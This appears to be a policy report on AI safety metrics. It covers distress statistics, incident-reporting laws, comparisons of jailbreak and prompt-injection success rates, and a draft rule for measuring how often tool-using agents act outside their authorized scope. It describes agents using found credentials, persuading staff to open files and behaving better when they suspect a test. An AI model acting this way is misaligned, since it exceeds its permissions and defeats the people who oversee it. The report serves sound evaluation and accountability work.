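| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures in the first row differ in both numerator and denominator. The 0.15% is the share of users whose conversations included *explicit* indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The 0.05% is the share of messages with *explicit or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, a broader definition. Knowing the number of messages per user is therefore not enough to convert one figure into the other.

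OpenAI describes the signs of psychosis or mania in the same way for users and messages, so a rough conversion is possible there:

share of messages ÷ share of users = flagged messages per flagged user ÷ all messages per user

The left side is 0.01 ÷ 0.07, or one seventh. If the average user sent 70 messages a week, a flagged user would have sent about ten flagged messages. But the published 0.01% is rounded and could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the true number could be between about 5 and 16.

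These percentages measure how often users show signs of distress, not how often ChatGPT fails. OpenAI points out that such distress exists in every society, and many of these users may have come to ChatGPT with a crisis that began elsewhere. The figures are more useful as the exposure when calculating how often ChatGPT responds badly to someone in crisis.

OpenAI estimated that its safety improvements had reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't publish the starting rate. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the first would leave ten times as many poor responses. OpenAI also reported that the new model followed the guidelines in 91% of difficult test conversations, but that isn't a rate for normal traffic. A disclosure rule could require the rates before and after a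 change.

The share of users who show these signs also has to be separated from the number of people who do. The Decoder multiplied 0.15% by roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week. If ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users and the share stayed at 0.15%, the number would rise by 50%, to 1.8 million. A crisis helpline would need to plan for the extra 600,000 people, although the average user would be no more likely to show these signs. Even if the share fell to 0.12%, the number would still rise by 20%, to 1.44 million.

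OpenAI's later posts don't update the share. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports improvements in tests.

Anthropic's published figures are not comparable with OpenAI's 0.15% because they measure different things. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single test messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of longer test conversations. These test results don't estimate how many users are at risk. Anthropic's research on emotional conversations uses real traffic, but it calculates rates per conversation rather than per user. It found that Claude resisted a user's request in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling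 conversations.

### What else can change the share

OpenAI's user figures cover one week, and a longer period could give a very different result. Among people who use ChatGPT every week, the share showing signs of suicidal planning at least once in a year would be 0.15% if the same 0.15% showed them each week, but about 7.5% if each week's 0.15% were chosen at random. The actual yearly share is presumably somewhere between the two, but the weekly figure isn't enough to estimate it more closely.

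The period also matters for detection. OpenAI's May post explains that some risks appear only across separate conversations, when a subtle sign in one changes the meaning of a request in another. A detector that read one message at a time would miss these cases. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can consider them. If the company also used those notes for counting, its estimate could rise even if its users hadn't changed.

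Detectors miss some real cases and flag some false ones, just as graders do in tests. Suppose 800,000 of 800 million weekly users (0.10%) show signs of suicidal planning. A detector catches 60% of them, or 480,000 people, and wrongly flags 0.09% of everyone else, or about 719,000. In total it flags about 1.2 million people, or 0.15% of users. If an upgrade let it catch 90% of the real cases and the false flags stayed the same, the share would rise to 0.18% even though no more people were in distress.

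OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false flags to catch enough real cases, but its post doesn't give the share of flags that are correct or the share of real cases it catches. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable.

A user count may also be a count of accounts rather than people. If 700 million people had 800 million accounts, and 1.2 million people showed signs of crisis on one account each, the share would be 0.15% of accounts but 0.17% of people. Shared accounts would instead lower the number of accounts relative to people.

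Finally, a developer may not see all use of its models. In a usage-data pilot in April and May 2026, Anthropic sampled conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans, but not from Team and Enterprise customers or companies that build on its models through its programming interface (API). Privacy may be a good reason for such a limit, but the limit has to apply to both the numerator and the denominator of a rate. If a developer found 5 million worrying messages among 10 billion from consumers, the rate would be 0.05%. If it then added 10 billion business messages to the denominator without checking them, the rate would fall to 0.025%.

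Anthropic learns of some users at risk through reports from other users or third parties rather than through its automated detection. A developer could also overstate its rate by adding such reports about business products to the numerator but dividing by consumer messages alone.

Incident rates are even harder to calculate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer may not see either the harms or the use. It can count downloads, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

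### What incident laws require

ObjectSecurity, a security software vendor, mentions no exposure figure in its account of the annual incident summaries due under California's SB 53 from 2027. One denominator wouldn't suit every kind of incident. For a stolen model that leads to an injury, the exposure might be the number of models in storage and how long companies kept them there. For an agent that deceives its developer, hours of operation would make more sense.

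The numbers will probably also be small. If the true average were three incidents a year, the count could easily double from two one year to four the next by chance. And because the state combines the companies' reports and removes their names, readers couldn't calculate a particular developer's incidents per user even if they knew how many users it had.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year how many times in the previous calendar year they issued a notification referring a user to a crisis service. They must also describe their protocols for suicidal ideation, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from the reports online.

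The law's list of required information omits exposure, and the report "shall include only" the listed information, so an operator can't add its number of users or conversations. The operator could still publish these figures elsewhere.

A high count of referrals could mean that many users were in crisis, or that the operator referred a large share of them to help. Suppose two operators each have 200,000 conversations in which a user is in crisis. One refers the user to help in half of them and reports 100,000 referrals, while the other does so in 90% and reports 180,000. A newspaper that ranked them by referrals could present the second operator as more dangerous, even though it was more careful.

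The count also depends on how each operator detects a crisis. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the Daily Journal notes that the law offers no guidance on which methods are suitable. Anthropic's detector on Claude.ai also flags fictional scenarios about suicide, and the website displays a banner with crisis resources. An operator with a similar system would include some people writing fiction in its referral count. The law doesn't specify whether five notices to one person count as five referrals or one, or whether operators should include users outside California.

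An earlier draft of the law would have been more informative. According to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it included two figures that the final law omits, which are how many times the operator detected suicidal ideation and how many times the chatbot itself brought up the subject. The first could have served as a denominator for referrals, although it would have missed every crisis the operator failed to detect. The second is closer to a count of the chatbot's own misbehavior.

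In September 2026 California added Adam's Law (SB 1119), which deals with children's use of companion chatbots. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) amends a neighboring section of the earlier law and does not change the referral count. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that operators that allow children will need a public channel for reporting incidents, and that the Attorney General must set up another by January 1, 2028. The counts from those channels will also need a denominator to be turned into rates.

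From July 2027, Adam's Law will also change exposure by requiring chatbots to limit children to two hours a day by default, though parents can adjust this. If children's average use fell from three hours a day to two and the risk per hour stayed the same, harms would fall by a third. The rate per user would show that fall but the rate per hour would not change, so it would be better to require both.

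The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Incident reporting for those systems will therefore probably start later than August 2026, the date Santoro gave in April. The incident duties for general-purpose models, which the Code of Practice covers, are separate.

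Santoro judged in April that the EU provisions had not solved the denominator problem, and the postponement doesn't change that. A company's duty to report starts with a single event, such as a death or a cybersecurity breach, so a regulator would need separate usage figures to calculate a rate. The EU already uses monthly user numbers to decide which online platforms must report on moderation twice a year, and it could ask AI companies for similar numbers.

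### The case for reporting without a denominator

Incident reports can still be useful. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for *adverse-event reporting*, in which companies, users or others send the government structured reports of harm. Regulators have long used such systems for medicines and transport. Their main argument is that some harms of general-purpose AI depend on context and become apparent only after release. For example, someone may adapt a model in a way that weakens its safety features, or use it for a purpose its developer never considered.

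A few reports can reveal a new kind of harm. Suppose three clinics report that an AI note-taking tool has confused two drugs with similar names, a mistake nobody had tested for. A regulator could warn every other clinic the next day without knowing whether the three errors came from 1,000 notes or 10 million. But to decide whether to withdraw the tool, the regulator would need to know the rate of such errors, and probably also the rate at which people make the same mistake.

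Regulators can compare the share of reports that concern a given problem across products. If 30 of 100 reports about one medical chatbot concern wrong doses, compared with 3 of 100 for similar products, the difference is worth investigating. The cause might be a fault in the chatbot, or a news story that prompted its users to report that problem.

Counts of reported incidents can't be used to rank companies or to show that AI is becoming safer. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and reports 80 of them, while another has 200 and reports 40. The first has half as many incidents but twice as many reports. A company with no reports at all may be very safe, or may have made it difficult to complain.

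Gailmard and colleagues recommend compulsory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for lesser harms. They warn that broad or vague duties could discourage people from taking part or flood the system with poor reports. This split also suits calculating rates, because only the compulsory reports would be consistent enough to use as the numerator. The government could collect exposure figures from the same companies once or twice a year, rather than with each incident report.

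Rough estimates of exposure may be good enough for some decisions. Santoro advises a project by the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact that aims to sort types of incident into phases, from rare to rapidly spreading to endemic, partly by estimating how widely people use the systems involved. A usage estimate that is off by a factor of two is still accurate enough to distinguish a harm that occurs once in 1,000 uses from one in a million, but not to show whether a developer has reduced that harm by 20% since last year.

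## Comparing safety figures from different developers

Suppose developer A reports that its model failed in 2% of attempts, and developer B reports that its model failed at least once in ten attempts on 15% of test cases. These two percentages alone don't show which model is safer.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates, which measure how often attacks get a model to do something it shouldn't. The two rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must validly measure its own quantity. In medicine, for example, finding that more patients survived two years on a new treatment than survived three years on the old one wouldn't show that the new treatment is better, even in a larger trial.

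AI researchers sometimes compare success rates that were calculated differently. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new way of jailbreaking a model succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established method on 31%. But the new method was tried 392 times on each request and the established method only once. A method that worked on 1% of independent tries would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

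### Eight things to check

A reader should first check whether the two figures match on the eight points below. Where they differ, the last column lists what the reader would need to convert one figure to match the other.

| Point | What to look for | What a conversion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The written definition of a failure, and whether partial help counts | The saved answers, so that someone can grade them again |
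| Population | Source and language of the cases, and the share of hard ones | Failure rates for the same groups of cases from both developers |
| Configuration | System prompt, tools, reasoning effort, and safeguards on or off | A second test in the matching configuration |
| Unit | Attempts, runs, cases, users or messages | The counts behind the percentage |
| Number of attempts | Attempts per case, and whether testing stopped at the first failure | Results at the same number of attempts |
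| Exclusions | How many runs the developer dropped, and why | The number dropped, which gives a range |
| Grader | Who or what judged the answers | The grader's error rates on each developer's model |
| Date | Versions of the model, the test set and the grader | An older model's results on both versions of the test |

If the figures differ on a point and the reader doesn't have what the last column requires, the reader shouldn't rank the models.

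Two tests with similar names can measure very different behavior. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that a model could answer many of them without breaking any reasonable policy. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model recorded as failing on most of that set might just be answering ordinary questions.

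The choice of grader alone can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight types of attack on three open-weight models. One type ranked first, with a 96% success rate, when the researchers counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but last, with 2.7%, when an AI grader checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only restated the request.

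Two systems' measured failure rates may not be comparable even if the same grader scores both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the grader correctly judges 80% of each system's answers, but the measured failure rates average 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A developer therefore needs to publish both of the grader's error rates for each system, since overall accuracy can hide the difference.

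Dates matter because a company can change a model's weights, system prompt, filters or tools without changing the product's name, as Ulurmak and Kurban point out. Figures from March and September for a model with the same name may therefore describe different systems.

### Converting B's figure

Suppose A and B match on everything except the unit and the number of attempts. If every case is equally risky and the attempts are independent, a reader can run the repeated-attempt formula backwards to get B's failure rate per attempt:

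1 − (1 − 0.15)^(1/10) = 1.6%

B's model has the lower failure rate on both measures, although its reported figure is higher. Converted to a rate per attempt, B's figure is 1.6%, compared with A's 2%. If A's figure is converted instead, A's model would fail at least once in ten attempts on 18.3% of cases, compared with 15% for B's.

The reversal depends on the assumptions that both developers drew their cases from the same population, that every case carries the same risk, and that the attempts are independent. If A used harder cases, its 2% might be the better result, and no formula could show this from the two percentages.

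The assumption of equal risk is the easiest to test against B's own numbers. B's model was tested on 100 cases, with ten attempts at each, and failed at least once on 15 of them. It therefore failed between 15 times (once per failed case) and 150 times (on every attempt at those cases) in 1,000 attempts, a rate of 1.5% to 15% per attempt. That rate was below A's 2% only if the model failed fewer than 20 times.

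In each row of this table, B would expect to report the same 15%, but the risk falls on fewer and fewer cases:

| Share of cases that can fail | Failure rate per attempt on those cases | Failure rate per attempt on all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 2.6% |
| 15% | 100% | 15% |

B's model does better than A's in the first two rows, about as well in the third, and worse in the last two. Unequal risk always makes B's true rate higher than the converted 1.6%, so the simple formula understates the rate for the developer that reports by case. This error can be large. In the prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.5, the 63% success rate over 100 attempts converts to 1.0% per attempt, but the measured rate was 4.7%.

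A reader can still work out the lowest possible failure rate per attempt by dividing the share of failed cases by the number of attempts. If B had reported 30%, its rate would have been at least 3%, so its model would have failed more often than A's, however the risk was spread across cases. This works only if B made all ten attempts at every case.

Some tests stop at the first failure, which makes even a published rate per attempt hard to use. Suppose developer B tests 100 cases up to ten times each, and 15 of them fail every time while the other 85 never fail. If B stops testing each case as soon as it fails, it records 15 failures in 865 attempts, or 1.7%, but a single attempt at a randomly chosen case would fail 15% of the time. The recorded rate is lower because the cases that fail most easily drop out early and account for few of the attempts.

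*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives formulas for two ways of making *N* attempts. If each attempt uses a newly drawn case, the chance of no failure is (1 − average rate)^*N*, as in the simple conversion. If all the attempts use the same case, and the risk varies between cases, the chance of no failure falls roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α depends on how the risk varies. When *N* is large, it falls much more slowly than under the first formula.

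Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of uneven risk in an experiment with two Llama 2 models. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings that control how a model picks its words. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. Two models with the same 20% rate could therefore differ considerably in how many requests succeed over repeated attempts.

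Even if all the assumptions held, the order could reverse again by chance. If B's 15% came from 100 cases, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 24%. That converts to between 0.9% and 2.6% per attempt, and A's 2% is well inside that range.

None of this would be necessary if developers published both rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports both for tests with an automated attacker called Shade. In several areas, including cyberattacks, only a small share of attempts succeeded, but the attacker could find a working method in most scenarios. The rate per attempt was low partly because Shade, by design, tries many unproductive approaches. A's 2% could likewise mean that its model is robust or that most of its attacker's attempts were unproductive.

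### How much developers publish

Most published results lack the information needed for these checks. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects public test results and links them to documentation about each test. In June 2026 the collection held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It includes AI evaluations of every kind, not just safety benchmarks.

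The software first matches up different names for the same model or test. It then checks whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether results from different sources agree.

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the only basic fields are the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

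Even if developers filled in both fields, readers would still lack much of the information they need to compare the figures fairly, because neither field covers the grader, the exclusions or the safeguards.

The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Ghosh and colleagues looked for, or about three of 28 fields. This probably understates what the benchmarks' creators wrote, because the software found a matching documentation record for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Two fields were empty for every benchmark, one of which Ghosh and colleagues had created for developers to fill in voluntarily.

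For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so nobody could check those figures against a second source. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%).

Ghosh and colleagues also give a much lower rate of disagreement, 7.2%, but its denominator is all of the roughly 900 pairs with results from more than one party. Many of those pairs presumably have no metric in common, so their scores can't disagree. The 51.9% rate is a better measure of how often two comparable figures diverge.

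Different methods probably do not explain all of that divergence, because the 5% threshold does not account for chance. If a model answers half the questions on a 100-question test correctly on average, its scores on two runs with the same setup will differ by more than five percentage points over 40% of the time.

Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% of results on tests of agents. But the collection of results draws heavily on public leaderboards and standard testing software, so it may miss many of the private safety tests that appear only in a system card.

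### STREAM and Audit Cards

STREAM, the proposed reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, tells developers what to publish about benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover six topics:

- the threat that the test relates to, which results would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability, and an example question;
- the number and type of questions, the scoring method, and how the developer checked its graders;
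- the exact model version, the safeguards in place, and how the developer tried to get the model's best performance;
- average and best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions;
- human scores for comparison, or a reason for leaving them out;
- the developer's conclusions, what evidence would prove them wrong, and any notable disagreement about them.

Some of these details could help someone build a weapon. A developer can withhold them from the public, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

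*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scores three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM. The three researchers helped write that standard, but they invited the companies to dispute the scores. OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19.

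There were seven criteria that no card met, including giving an example question and fully explaining how the developer got the best performance out of the model. The companies published these cards before STREAM existed, so the scores don't measure compliance, and newer cards may do better.

Developers can follow STREAM by documenting their methods, even if those methods differ from one another. All three cards included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had its models pick a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

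One developer could use the easy format and another the hard one, and both could meet every STREAM criterion. A reader would then know that the scores aren't comparable, but would still have no way to compare the models. In 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) told California's AI policy working group that companies use different technical methods to assess the same risk, which makes direct comparison difficult. It asked for enough detail for independent experts to replicate the tests.

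*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a template that adds information about who ran the test and under what conditions. It covers who the evaluators were, how the developer chose and paid them, what access, time and computing power they had, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. It also covers what changes to the model would make the findings out of date.

The time and access evaluators had affect how much weight to give each failure rate, though they don't help a reader convert one rate into another. A 2% failure rate from evaluators who had three days and no access to the model's internal workings is weaker evidence of safety than the same rate from a team with three months and full access.

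Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 to 2 on each part of the template. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for acknowledging limitations (1.30) and lowest for how the developer chose and paid the evaluators (0.15). The score for access and resources was 0.35. These scores measure openness, so a report that disclosed and justified a lack of outside review could get full marks on that part.

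### Putting figures on one scale afterwards

Ulurmak and Kurban tried to harmonise figures that companies had published. They collected seven indicators for each of ten models, including capability, privacy, and resistance to one attack and to 100 attacks. They then put all 70 values on a common scale where higher is better.

Ulurmak and Kurban classify 13 of the 70 values as estimates. In a separate table showing which values they took directly from a public source, they label 27 as estimated and five more as a mix of reported and estimated figures. They treat the two classifications as distinct, but a reader who saw only the first would think the evidence more complete than it is.

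The gaps are worst for repeated attacks, where only two of the ten figures came directly from a source. Llama 4 has the highest score for resistance to 100 attempts (0.52), followed by Mistral Large 3 (0.48) and GPT-5.3 (0.40), but all three scores are listed as estimates in the second table. Claude Opus 4.5 comes fourth with 0.37, the highest score reported directly by a source.

Better data alone wouldn't solve the problem. The 0.37 for Claude Opus 4.5 matches its 63% failure rate against prompt injection (1 − 0.63). Another company might report how often its model gives in to direct requests for dangerous advice, which also fits on a scale from 0 to 1 but measures a different weakness. Ulurmak and Kurban say that normalising the values doesn't make the test protocols equivalent, and they present the table as an illustration, not a ranking.

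They also advise against filling such gaps by extrapolating from a single-attempt rate unless the researcher specifies the attacker, the grader, the number of attempts, the stopping rule and how the attempts depend on one another. Chouldechova and colleagues found that even careful readers often can't correct a bad comparison without very detailed records of the original test. They had to run new experiments for their own study because the existing logs weren't enough.

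## Writing and enforcing a disclosure rule for one safety metric

Researchers have proposed several ways to make AI developers report what they know about their systems, but most proposals let developers choose the metric, at least initially.

*Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, by Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, makes the most prescriptive proposal. Each jurisdiction would set up an AI Office to choose compulsory measures from a catalogue. The catalogue would define each measure, including the data to test on, precisely enough to make results comparable, and would keep each version as measures change. Results would go into a register in which every AI system has its own identifier. Buckley and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions and found only one standardized measure in force, New York City's impact ratio for hiring tools.

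In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, the technology publisher O'Reilly (2023) proposes modelling AI disclosure on accounting. American listed companies must report their finances, an independent board writes the detailed rules, and auditors check the accounts. O'Reilly wants AI developers to start by disclosing the metrics they already use to manage their systems, and regulators to formalize the best of these later. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) reports that his AI Disclosures Project struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology and "didn't get very far initially". The project now focuses more on the logs and monitoring data that companies already collect.

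*A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* (Yap and Lim, 2022) would let each company choose its own fairness metric and explain the choice, because some fairness metrics conflict mathematically. If two groups of borrowers default at different rates, a lender's model generally can't give risk scores that mean the same thing for both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both. A regulator that prescribed one of these metrics would therefore force companies to give up another. The argument is weaker for failure rates, because a developer can publish both a rate per task and a rate per run.

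Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, focus more on who receives the information. Under their proposal, developers would give the government details of how they build and deploy models. They would share information about risks and safeguards more widely, with outside experts and with other developers that report in return.

| Proposal | Who chooses the metric | Who sees the result |
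|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues | An AI Office in each jurisdiction | The public, as far as the office allows |
| O'Reilly | Developers at first, then a standards body | Regulators and the public |
| Yap and Lim | The company, with reasons | The public |
| Kolt and colleagues | Mostly the developer | Government, participating developers and selected experts |

### A draft rule: what it covers and counts

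The rule drafted here requires disclosure of one metric, the share of assigned tasks in which a tool-using agent acts outside its authorized scope. This behavior is easier to define than "unsafe advice" because it usually leaves a trace in a log. The rule also needs a common test, because OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested for this behavior separately and got opposite rankings of the same two models.

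The clause on covered firms uses California's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It applies to the whole corporate group, so a company can't avoid filing by moving an agent to a subsidiary. It covers every model the group offers with access to tools, as well as agents that only its own staff use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should also include internal use, because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

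The definition of the behavior might read:

> An agent acts outside its authorized scope if it, or any program or agent it starts, accesses or tries to access a system, account or file that is not on the task's scope list, or uses a credential the list does not grant.

Suppose an agent is allowed to read a project folder and finds an administrator's password in it. Reading the file is within scope, but using the password isn't. Trying the password counts even if the test environment blocks it, while asking a person for permission and waiting doesn't. The definition misses some harm, since an agent that deletes the wrong files inside its own folder has stayed within scope.

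An independent test body writes the tasks and their scope lists. If developers wrote the lists, they could make them so broad that almost nothing fell outside them. The body keeps 200 tasks confidential, publishes 20 similar ones as examples, and replaces a quarter of the confidential set every year. The confidential set has 160 ordinary tasks, which an agent can finish within its scope, and 40 blocked tasks, which it can finish only by exceeding its scope. The right response to a blocked task is to stop and say so. Each year's replacements keep the same mix.

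Buckley and colleagues recommend telling developers the aims and structure of a test but not its contents, and testing systems in an environment that prevents the systems from passing the contents on. This is difficult when a model runs on its developer's own computers, because the test tasks have to go through those computers. Replacing tasks each year limits the damage if a developer keeps copies. Closing off the test environment also protects outsiders, given what happened when the AI Security Institute left internet access on.

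### Running the test and calculating the figure

The developer connects its agent to the test body's servers, which issue the tasks and log every action. The configuration clause requires the developer to run the whole test twice, once on the product as most customers get it, with its usual safeguards, instructions and level of reasoning, and once on the same model without the added safeguards. The filing identifies the exact version of each part.

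The agent gets ten runs at each task, and a task fails if any of the ten contains an out-of-scope action. The formula is:

out-of-scope task rate = tasks with at least one out-of-scope run ÷ tasks assigned × 100

The denominator is the number of tasks assigned, because a developer could shrink the number completed by having its agent give up on tasks. Timeouts, refusals and runs in which the agent cheats are all included. A run can be excluded only for a fault in the test body's software, in which case the developer repeats it and reports the original as void.

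Several companion figures go beside the rate:

- the share of runs with an out-of-scope action;
- separate rates for ordinary and blocked tasks, and for new and retained ones;
- the same rates without safeguards;
- the share of ordinary runs that the agent completed within scope;
- the number of failed tasks at each of three levels of severity;
- the number of void runs, and the number in which the agent showed signs of suspecting a test.

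### Filing, correcting and reviewing

A developer files when it releases a model, and again every year for whatever version is on sale on October 1. Because the tasks change, two models released eight months apart may have been tested on different ones, but each year's October 1 filings all use the same tasks.

A developer may publish any other figure about out-of-scope behavior if it shows the prescribed rate at least as prominently and reconciles the two, much as Regulation G requires for adjusted profits. A senior executive signs a statement that the filing is accurate.

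The filings go into a database that anyone can download. When a developer corrects a figure, the database keeps the old one and records the date, the reason and who found the mistake. British employers also have to give reasons when they change their pay-gap figures, but the public never sees those reasons.

Every two years, an independent panel reviews the metric and the thresholds for covered firms. The prescribed test expires after four years unless the regulator renews it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of California's law will also depend partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

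### A sample filing

An imaginary developer, Example AI, files these results for its new agent:

| | Tasks with an out-of-scope run | Runs with an out-of-scope action |
|---|---|---|
| 160 ordinary tasks | 4 (2.5%) | 6 of 1,600 (0.4%) |
| 40 blocked tasks | 10 (25.0%) | 34 of 400 (8.5%) |
| All 200 tasks | 14 (7.0%) | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) |
| All 200 tasks, without safeguards | 26 (13.0%) | 100 of 2,000 (5.0%) |

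The prescribed rate is 7.0%. The agent completed 80% of ordinary runs within scope, and 12 runs were void. In nine of the 14 failed tasks, the worst thing the agent did was look at something it shouldn't have. In four it changed something or used a forbidden credential, and in one it would have harmed an outside organisation.

The 7.0% doesn't predict how often customers will have trouble, because a fifth of the tasks are blocked and far fewer may be in real work. A customer who thinks that 1% of its own tasks are blocked can reweight the rates per run:

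0.99 × 0.375% + 0.01 × 8.5% = 0.46%

The result is also less exact than it looks. Treating the 200 tasks as a random sample of similar ones gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 11%. For the 40 blocked tasks alone, the interval is about 13% to 41%, so a rival's 30%, which is only two more failed tasks, is little evidence of a real difference. The test body could narrow these intervals by writing more tasks, but that would cost more.

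Example AI would rather advertise that its agent goes out of scope in only 0.4% of runs. That is true, and the rule allows it with this reconciliation:

| Step | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed figure | 14 of 200 tasks | 7.0% |
| Leave out the blocked tasks | 4 of 160 tasks | 2.5% |
| Count runs instead of tasks | 6 of 1,600 runs | 0.4% |

### How Example AI might game the rule

| What the developer does | Published rate | Clause that reveals or prevents it |
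|---|---|---|
| Writes off eight bad runs as software faults | 3.0% | Exclusions: void runs rise from 12 to 20 |
| Makes the agent abandon ordinary tasks whenever it is unsure | As low as 5.0% | Companion figures: the agent completes fewer ordinary runs |
| Trains the agent on last year's tasks | 4.0% | Companion figures: the agent does much worse on new tasks |
| Tests a stricter version than it sells | Lower | Configuration: an outsider can test the version on sale |
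| Moves the agent to a subsidiary | None | Covered firms: the whole group has to file |

In the first row, eight of the 14 failed tasks went wrong in only one run out of ten. Example AI blames the test software for those eight runs, voids them and gets clean results when it repeats them. That leaves six failed tasks and raises the number of void runs from 12 to 20. A suspicious reader can assume that every void run hid an out-of-scope action on a different task that otherwise passed, which would bring the total to 26 failed tasks, or 13%. The honest filing has the same upper limit, because its 14 failures and 12 void runs also add up to 26. Calling failures faults therefore improves the developer's headline figure but doesn't change the upper limit.

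In the training example, suppose the agent fails on two of the 150 retained tasks (1.3%) and six of the 50 new ones (12%). The overall failure rate is 4.0%, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two sets with the same mix of tasks. The new tasks might be harder, and the test body can check this by running an older model on both sets.

The rule is weakest against an agent that behaves better whenever it suspects it is being tested, and the companion figure on suspicion counts only agents that show their suspicion.

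### Checking the figures

The database can do the simplest checks itself. With 40 blocked tasks, the rate for those tasks must be a multiple of 2.5%, so 26% is impossible. The overall rate must be a multiple of 0.5%. The number of bad runs must be between one and ten times the number of failed tasks, and the three severity counts must add up to the number of failed tasks. The database should reject any filing that breaks these rules. Rejecting impossible figures would have stopped the 4.8% of British pay-gap filings that contained them. Invented figures can still pass all of these checks.

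Someone has to check the records to catch invented figures. Software can compare most actions with the scope list, but people have to judge some cases, such as an email in which the agent talks a colleague into opening a file for it. Suppose Example AI reported 40 bad runs and wrongly marked another 20 as clean. If an auditor reads the logs of 200 runs picked at random from the 1,960 marked clean, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of those 20.

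An outside body should also repeat the test on a copy of the product that it buys like any other customer. The results won't match exactly, because agents don't behave identically every time. Chance could easily explain 17 failed tasks instead of 14, but probably not 30. The rule therefore needs to state in advance how large a difference triggers an investigation.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out significant deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't yet consider the top two feasible. The database could show the level of assurance next to each figure,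 so that readers don't mistake a light check for a thorough one.

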